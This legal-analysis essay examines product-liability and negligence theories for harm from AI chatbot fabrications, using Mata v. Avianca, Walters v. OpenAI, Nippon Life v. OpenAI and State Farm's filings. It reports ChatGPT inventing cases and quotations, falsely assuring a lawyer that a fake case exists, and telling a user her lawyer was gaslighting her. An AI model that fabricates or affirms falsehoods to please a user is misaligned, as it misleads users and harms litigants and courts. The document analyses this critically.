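The increased-harm doctrine, in section 16 of the Restatement on product liability, covers defects that make an injury worse. If a weak car roof aggravates the injuries from a crash, the maker pays for the added harm, or for all of the harm if the two can't be separated. The doctrine could help a client whose lawsuit would have failed anyway but who also had to pay a penalty because of an invented case. It helps less when the fabrication caused the whole loss. The claimant must still show that the defect added to the harm, which is the point in dispute.

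The loss-of-chance doctrine treats the lost chance itself as the injury. If a doctor's mistake reduces a patient's chance of survival from 40% to 10% and the patient dies, the family can't prove that the mistake caused the death, because the patient would probably have died anyway. Some states let the family recover damages for the lost 30 percentage points instead.

Proportional damages would fit the statistics on chatbot errors better than an all-or-nothing rule. Suppose 100 people each lose $30,000 to errors by a model, and a safer version would have caught a third of those errors. Under the 50% rule, nobody recovers anything, although the company could have prevented about $1 million in losses. If each person instead recovered a third of their loss, the company would pay about that amount. If the safer version would have caught 68% of the errors, all 100 people would recover in full under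 the 50% rule, although about 32 of them would have suffered the error anyway.

But courts have mostly confined loss of chance to medical malpractice. The doctrine also needs a specific number, and a range of 23% to 100% doesn't supply one. If the court used the average for both lawyers in the example, it would award them the same amount, which would be too little for the one with a good replay and too much for the other. Proportional payment is therefore most attractive when a replay is impossible.

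### The European Union's presumptions

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) writes several such rules into legislation. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product, a question American courts are still debating. A product is defective if it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, so the claimant does not have to propose an alternative design. The existence of a better product does not by itself prove a defect.

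Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link, but three rules in the directive help them:

- If the claim is plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- Once the claimant has established a defect, the court presumes causation if the damage is "of a kind typically consistent with the defect in question".
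- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court presumes a defect, causation or both, provided the claimant shows that what it is presuming is likely.

The company can rebut all three presumptions. An invented fact is typical of a model that answers when it should abstain, so the second rule would cover most injuries that people suffer by relying on invented facts. The company could rebut that presumption with a replay showing that a reasonable safeguard would not have stopped the harmful reply. The best argument for the presumption is that it gives this work to the party that has the model, the logs and the hidden instructions. The main argument against it is that some companies will lose because they can't rerun an old system, even though the safeguard would have failed.

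Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling on pacemakers, in which the EU's top court held that devices from a group with an abnormally high failure rate could be considered defective without proof that a particular patient's device was faulty. In 2017 the court allowed national courts to infer both defect and causation in a vaccine case from serious, specific and consistent evidence, even without scientific consensus. The pacemaker ruling supports using a model's overall error rate to prove a defect, but it doesn't show that a safer model would have answered one person's question correctly.

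The directive would not help the lawyer who cited an invented case, because it doesn't cover fines or lost lawsuits. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and loss of data not used for work. Someone who became ill after following invented medical advice could claim under it if the other conditions were met.

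Each country's own law still governs claims for purely financial loss. The EU had planned a separate AI Liability Directive to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the gaps this left with a member of the European Parliament who wants new legislation. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that lawmakers were split in October over whether to bring such rules back.

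## Which fabrications in real disputes would these designs have stopped?

Court records describe some fabrications in enough detail to judge what each design would probably have done about them. The table covers errors from four disputes. The existence check here is a program that compares each citation's case name, volume and page number, and withholds any citation it can't match.

| Dispute and error | Abstention when unsure | Retrieval | Existence check | Support check |
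|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata v. Avianca*: six invented cases | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| *Walters v. OpenAI*: invented accusation of embezzlement | Probably | Only with the right document | No | Only with the right document |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*: one nonexistent citation | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*: encouragement to reopen a settled case | Probably not | Perhaps | No | Probably not |
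| State Farm's filings: seven nonexistent citations | Perhaps | Probably | Yes | Yes |
| State Farm's filings: false quotations from real cases | Perhaps | Perhaps | No | Yes |

The answers for the existence check are close to certain, because anyone can look up a citation. The others are estimates.

### *Mata v. Avianca*

The lawyer with the late airline claim resembles a real one, Steven Schwartz of New York. His client, Roberto Mata, said a metal serving cart had hit his knee on a flight. The airline, Avianca, asked a federal court to dismiss the suit because Mata had filed it after the two-year deadline in an air-travel treaty. Schwartz wanted to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline.

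According to Judge Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), when Schwartz first told ChatGPT to argue his point, it gave a general explanation and cited no cases. It made up cases when he then asked for supporting case law, specific federal holdings and "more cases". His brief cited six invented decisions, including *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly from a federal appeals court.

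An existence check would have stopped all six. The volume and page given for *Varghese*, for example, belong to an unrelated case with a different name. This check was already feasible in early 2023. Schwartz testified that he knew of free websites where anyone could enter a citation and read the decision.

Retrieval would probably have stopped the six fabricated cases as well, though it might have replaced them with real cases that didn't help. The brief already had this problem. Avianca's lawyers couldn't find most of the cases it cited, and they said the few they did find didn't support Schwartz's points.

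The effect of abstention is harder to judge. Schwartz's later prompts all assumed that favorable cases existed. GPT-4 usually handled such requests well in the Stanford test, but Schwartz asked repeatedly, and he used an older model because OpenAI did not release GPT-4 until two weeks after he filed the brief. He gave the court all his prompts and the model's answers, so if OpenAI still has the model, an expert could test whether a two-answer filter would have caught the invented cases.

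When Schwartz asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was real, it replied that the case "does indeed exist". In his first affidavit, Schwartz implied this had misled him. He later said he asked only after he had given the cases to the court, when he already suspected they were fake. If the later account is true, the false assurance caused none of the harm. Castel treated the changing story as evidence of bad faith.

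The judge ordered two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to notify their client and every judge whom ChatGPT had falsely named as the author of a fake opinion, according to LawNext's *Court Imposes Sanctions on Lawyers Who Filed Bogus Cases* (2023). Avianca had also spent time and money exposing the invented cases. Without them, the judge would not have imposed these sanctions and Avianca would not have had to do that work.

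However, Schwartz had looked for the full text of *Varghese*, failed to find it and said nothing. It is unclear from his testimony whether he did this before filing the brief or before a later affidavit. Either way, he ignored a failed search, so a product that only flagged doubtful citations might not have stopped him. One that withheld them would have left him with no invented cases to file.

### *Walters v. OpenAI*

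In 2023 the journalist Frederick Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. Several attempts failed before ChatGPT produced a fictitious summary (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*). The summary falsely said that the lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling from the group. Goldman notes in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that the suit was filed after the model's training data ended, so the model could not have learned its contents.

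An existence check would have passed this answer, because the lawsuit was real. Abstention is the most promising design here, because the earlier attempts had produced no summary and a safer model only had to keep declining when Riehl asked again. A two-answer filter would probably have caught the accusation too, since a model with no information about a lawsuit is unlikely to produce the same false story twice. Retrieval and a support check would have helped only if the system had obtained the complaint itself. Volokh's proposal to recheck any text that accuses someone of misconduct was meant for this kind of error.

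Identifying a harm that any of these designs would have prevented is much harder. Riehl doubted the answer and knew within 90 minutes that it was false. Walters conceded that he had suffered no actual damages. A Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly for that reason and partly because a reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the answer as fact.

### *Nippon Life v. OpenAI*

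Nippon Life's March complaint (2026) describes a much larger loss. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability benefits claim with the insurer in January 2024 and given up her right to sue over it. A year later, her lawyer told her the case could not be reopened. She uploaded his message to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her. According to the complaint, ChatGPT concluded that he was.

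Dela Torre fired her lawyers and asked ChatGPT how to undo the settlement. It drafted a motion under a real federal rule that allows courts to reopen judgments in limited circumstances. The judge refused in February 2025, finding that her "second thoughts" were not a valid reason. She then added Nippon to a second lawsuit, in which the insurer alleges she filed 44 motions, requests and similar papers, all with ChatGPT's help.

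One of those papers cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.*, supposedly a 2013 decision by a federal court in South Carolina. The volume and page numbers lead to two unrelated employment cases from Tennessee. The Supreme Court of Illinois decided a real case of that name in 2011, also about an arbitration clause, so ChatGPT may have attached a false citation and description to a real name. Checking only the name would have missed this error, and checking only the page number would have missed *Varghese*.

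When someone later asked ChatGPT about *Carr*, it gave the same year and the same false citation, which suggests that an agreement filter might have missed the error. But the question supplied the case name, and Dela Torre's paper was already on the court's docket, where a model with web access could have found the citation.

Stopping the citation would have made little difference to Nippon's loss. The complaint lists 88 papers across the two lawsuits and claims about $300,000 in costs. If every paper cost the same to answer, the one citing *Carr* accounted for about $3,400, or roughly 1%. That estimate of the saving is probably too high, because Dela Torre could have filed the same paper without the citation.

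Most of the cost came from the decision to reopen a settled dispute, which no citation check would have prevented. The rule ChatGPT relied on is real, and whether it applied depended on facts that only Dela Torre had supplied, such as her account of being pressured to sign. Retrieval might have found decisions showing how reluctant courts are to undo settlements, but she had already rejected accurate advice from a lawyer who knew the case. She had also fired her lawyer, and Hicks observes that catching a weak argument takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case.

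Abstention as researchers have tested it would not have helped much either. Whether a lawyer's message amounts to gaslighting is partly a matter of opinion, so tests on trivia questions are little help in predicting when a model would decline to answer. *Designed to Cross*, a Stanford Law School commentary on the case, calls the dispute a design problem, not a hallucination problem. It proposes a different kind of refusal, in which the system would never give a legal conclusion tailored to one person's situation, however confident it was.

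That design would probably have stopped both the verdict on the lawyer and the draft motion. It would also have withheld sound legal help from everyone else, including people who can't afford a lawyer. The two-answer filter's favorable tradeoff between errors and lost answers is therefore not evidence for that design. According to the post, the alternative design has existed since 2012, but its author published only a principle that year. A claimant would still have to show that software could distinguish legal information from legal advice in an open-ended conversation.

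### State Farm's outside counsel

In August 2026, lawyers defending the insurer State Farm in Los Angeles admitted that their filings contained fabrications. A homeowner, Fa'alagilagi Meni-Siliga, had sued State Farm and others over failed repairs after a fire. According to CalMatters' *State Farm defense lawyers admit AI generated fake cases in LA lawsuit*, Jacquelene Robinson, one of the insurer's lawyers, confirmed that seven case citations across eight filings did not exist. Some case titles and quotations were also wrong.

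Robinson had used Irys, an AI tool for lawyers. She wrote that she mistakenly believed it was connected to her firm's Westlaw subscription and that it "performed an internal cite check". CalMatters describes her filings but not the prompts she gave the tool, so it is hard to say whether a model would have abstained.

An existence check would have caught the seven citations, and Irys may already have offered one. Brinsa found in *Legal AI Can Fail Before It Answers* that the company's documentation in August described a case-law search and a separate citation checker, but cautions that this doesn't establish which features Robinson had or used. If the checker was available to her, the obvious alternative design is the same product with the check running automatically. The company could hardly call that infeasible, although it could argue that Robinson should have run the check herself.

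Catching the false quotations requires a simple support check, in which a program searches the cited decision for the quoted words. This takes no legal judgment. The check is a more practical version of Volokh's suggestion that a chatbot search its training data for its quotations.

The fabrications did modest harm. The homeowner's lawyers spent time finding the errors, and the firm apologized and filed corrected versions, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1658*. Meni-Siliga lost her home to foreclosure, but she attributes that to the failed repairs, which came long before the fabrications.

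### The number and mix of errors

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that AI fabricated. By November 2026 it contained more than 2,000 decisions from around the world, according to Hicks. Most of these cases involved people representing themselves, but more than 800 involved licensed lawyers.

These totals are not an error rate, because the database includes only fabrications that a court wrote about. It also can't measure how often AI misdescribes real cases, because a court is less likely to notice a misdescription than a case that doesn't exist.

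Individual disputes suggest that invented cases can be a small part of the problem. In *Tercero v. Sacramento Logistics* (2025), the defendants complained about a motion they believed AI had written. By their count, two of the cases it cited did not exist, ten did not contain the words quoted from them, and twelve did not support the points made. An existence check would have caught two of these 24 errors, and a search for the quoted words would have caught another ten. Catching the remaining twelve would have required understanding the decisions.

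The invented *Varghese* opinion contained a similar mixture. Castel lists twelve of the decisions it cited. Four did not exist, two had the name of a real case but a false citation, and six had correct names and citations but did not contain the quoted words or support the point. A lookup that matched both name and citation would have caught the first six.

### The person who did not check

In each of these disputes, a person decided what to do with the chatbot's answer. Tort lawyers use the term "intervening cause" for a later act that contributes to a harm. Such an act usually relieves the maker of liability only if it was so unforeseeable or extraordinary that the court treats it as superseding the defect. Otherwise the maker can still be liable, although many states reduce the damages of a claimant who was also careless.

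In early 2023, an AI company could have argued that it did not expect lawyers to cite cases they had never read in court filings. With more than 2,000 decisions now on record, that argument is very weak. It is even weaker when the safeguard at issue is an existence check, which is useful because some people won't look up citations themselves. Treating their failure to do so as a superseding cause would defeat the purpose of the check.

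The strength of the argument also depends on who is suing. Schwartz would make a poor claimant, because he had a professional duty to verify his filings and the judge found that he acted in bad faith. Mata did nothing wrong, but his natural claim is against his lawyers, and an AI company would argue that their conduct caused any loss. Avianca and Nippon are in the strongest position, because neither used the chatbot or could have stopped the papers before they arrived, and part of their loss was the cost of checking them.

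Warnings affect these people differently. They helped OpenAI defend itself against Walters because Riehl had seen them and knew from experience that ChatGPT could invent things. Schwartz was new to ChatGPT and assumed that it was "like a super search engine". Robinson mistakenly believed that a safeguard was already running, so a mark beside every unchecked citation would have been more useful to her than a general notice that AI makes errors.

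In *Nippon Life*, OpenAI argues that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice, and that Dela Torre was responsible for her own arguments, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*. Nippon made no such agreement. The complaint dates OpenAI's first prohibition on tailored legal advice to 29 October 2025, months after Dela Torre filed her motion. If that is right, the prohibition could not have warned her, but *Designed to Cross* dates it to October 2024.

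According to the same post, a maker can't use a disclaimer to excuse a design that is unreasonably dangerous in foreseeable use. These disputes give that argument some support. Schwartz ignored a failed search and Dela Torre ignored her lawyer, so more information might not have changed what either did. A safeguard that withholds an invented case depends less on the user's judgment.

### Financial and reputational loss

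The losses in these four disputes were a penalty, legal fees, wasted time and, in Walters's case, an alleged injury to reputation. None of the disputes involves a physical injury caused by a fabrication. Under the economic-loss rule, American courts generally do not allow product liability claims for financial loss alone.

One reason is that a buyer can protect itself through the price, a warranty or other contract terms. Another is that a single error can cause financial harm to a very large number of people, while physical injury is usually more limited. Injury to reputation falls under defamation law, which requires proof of fault partly to protect free speech. The Georgia court treated Walters as a public figure, so he had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. A product claim that required no proof of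 fault would have bypassed that protection.

The first reason applies to a law firm that subscribes to a chatbot but not to Nippon, which had no contract with OpenAI to negotiate. The second applies more strongly to Nippon. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) cites two studies that flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without lawyers. If every opponent could recover the cost of answering such filings, the liability would be very large, and much of it would be for filings that contained no fabrication.

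Nippon accuses OpenAI of inducing Dela Torre to break her settlement, helping her misuse the courts and practicing law without a license. It makes no product liability claim. The first two claims cover financial loss, but they require knowledge and intent, and OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is incapable of either. Evidence that a safer design was available may show that OpenAI was careless, but it does little to prove that the company intended to interfere with a settlement.

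In a later brief, Nippon argued that "under traditional products liability doctrine" OpenAI is responsible for its tool. *Designed to Cross* likewise recommends treating the dispute as a design-defect case, because the risk was foreseeable and OpenAI could have built in refusals. The post does not explain how Nippon would overcome the economic-loss rule, probably the most serious obstacle to that approach.

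A claimant with a physical injury avoids this obstacle. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* describes a man who alleges that inaccurate medical advice from ChatGPT led him to delay treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs. Product liability law is most useful to claimants in injury cases like this one, but citation lookups, the most reliable safeguard against fabrication, don't help with medical advice.

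### What courts have said about precautions

No court appears to have ruled yet on whether abstention or retrieval is a reasonable alternative design for a chatbot that fabricates. Castel ruled on the lawyers' conduct, not ChatGPT's design, and the Los Angeles lawsuit is about a damaged house. In May 2026, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss *Nippon Life*, and Kalish described the case as still pending on 9 October.

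The Georgia court came closest, because it considered whether OpenAI had been negligent. Cason found that Walters had offered no evidence of what procedures a reasonable publisher in OpenAI's position would have used. OpenAI's expert called the company's efforts to reduce errors "industry-leading", and Walters did not rebut this. Walters argued instead that releasing a chatbot known to hallucinate was negligent in itself. Cason rejected this argument because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful the developer had been.

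A claimant might still succeed under the ruling by identifying a specific precaution and measuring its benefits and costs. Goldman points out that a test based on industry practice raises the question of whether a company should have adopted a newer method that works better than the usual ones. OpenAI is also large enough to help set the industry's standard, which makes that standard easier for it to meet. Goldman thinks the lawsuit was so weak that other courts can learn little from it.

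*Architectural Negligence*, Stanford Law School's sequel to *Designed to Cross*, treats two March 2026 verdicts against Meta as encouraging for Nippon. In one, a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that caused addiction and mental health harms, and awarded $6 million. The verdict supports the general idea that people can sue over a platform's design, but it did not concern false statements or an insurer's legal fees.

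A Chinese court has considered precautions against hallucination more directly. In June 2025, according to Sixth Tone, a chatbot told a user named Liang about a university campus that did not exist, insisted that the campus was real and offered compensation if the answer was wrong. Liang sued for nearly 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), but the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. According to Cai's *Navigating the ghosts in the machine*, the court treated the chatbot as a service, so Liang had to prove fault, and it found neither fault nor actual harm.

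Cai discusses this ruling alongside a German case, a second Chinese one and *Walters*, and concludes that courts increasingly hold AI providers responsible for managing and reducing the risk of hallucination. Song and Wang report that the company in the Hangzhou case met its duty of care by warning users and applying accuracy measures common in the industry. The court did not require the company to eliminate errors.

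That standard differs from section 2(b) of the American Restatement, because a company can match its competitors and still have omitted a reasonable alternative design. If retrieval was among the measures the Hangzhou court accepted, the court credited the company for taking a precaution, which is different from deciding that a chatbot without retrieval is defective.
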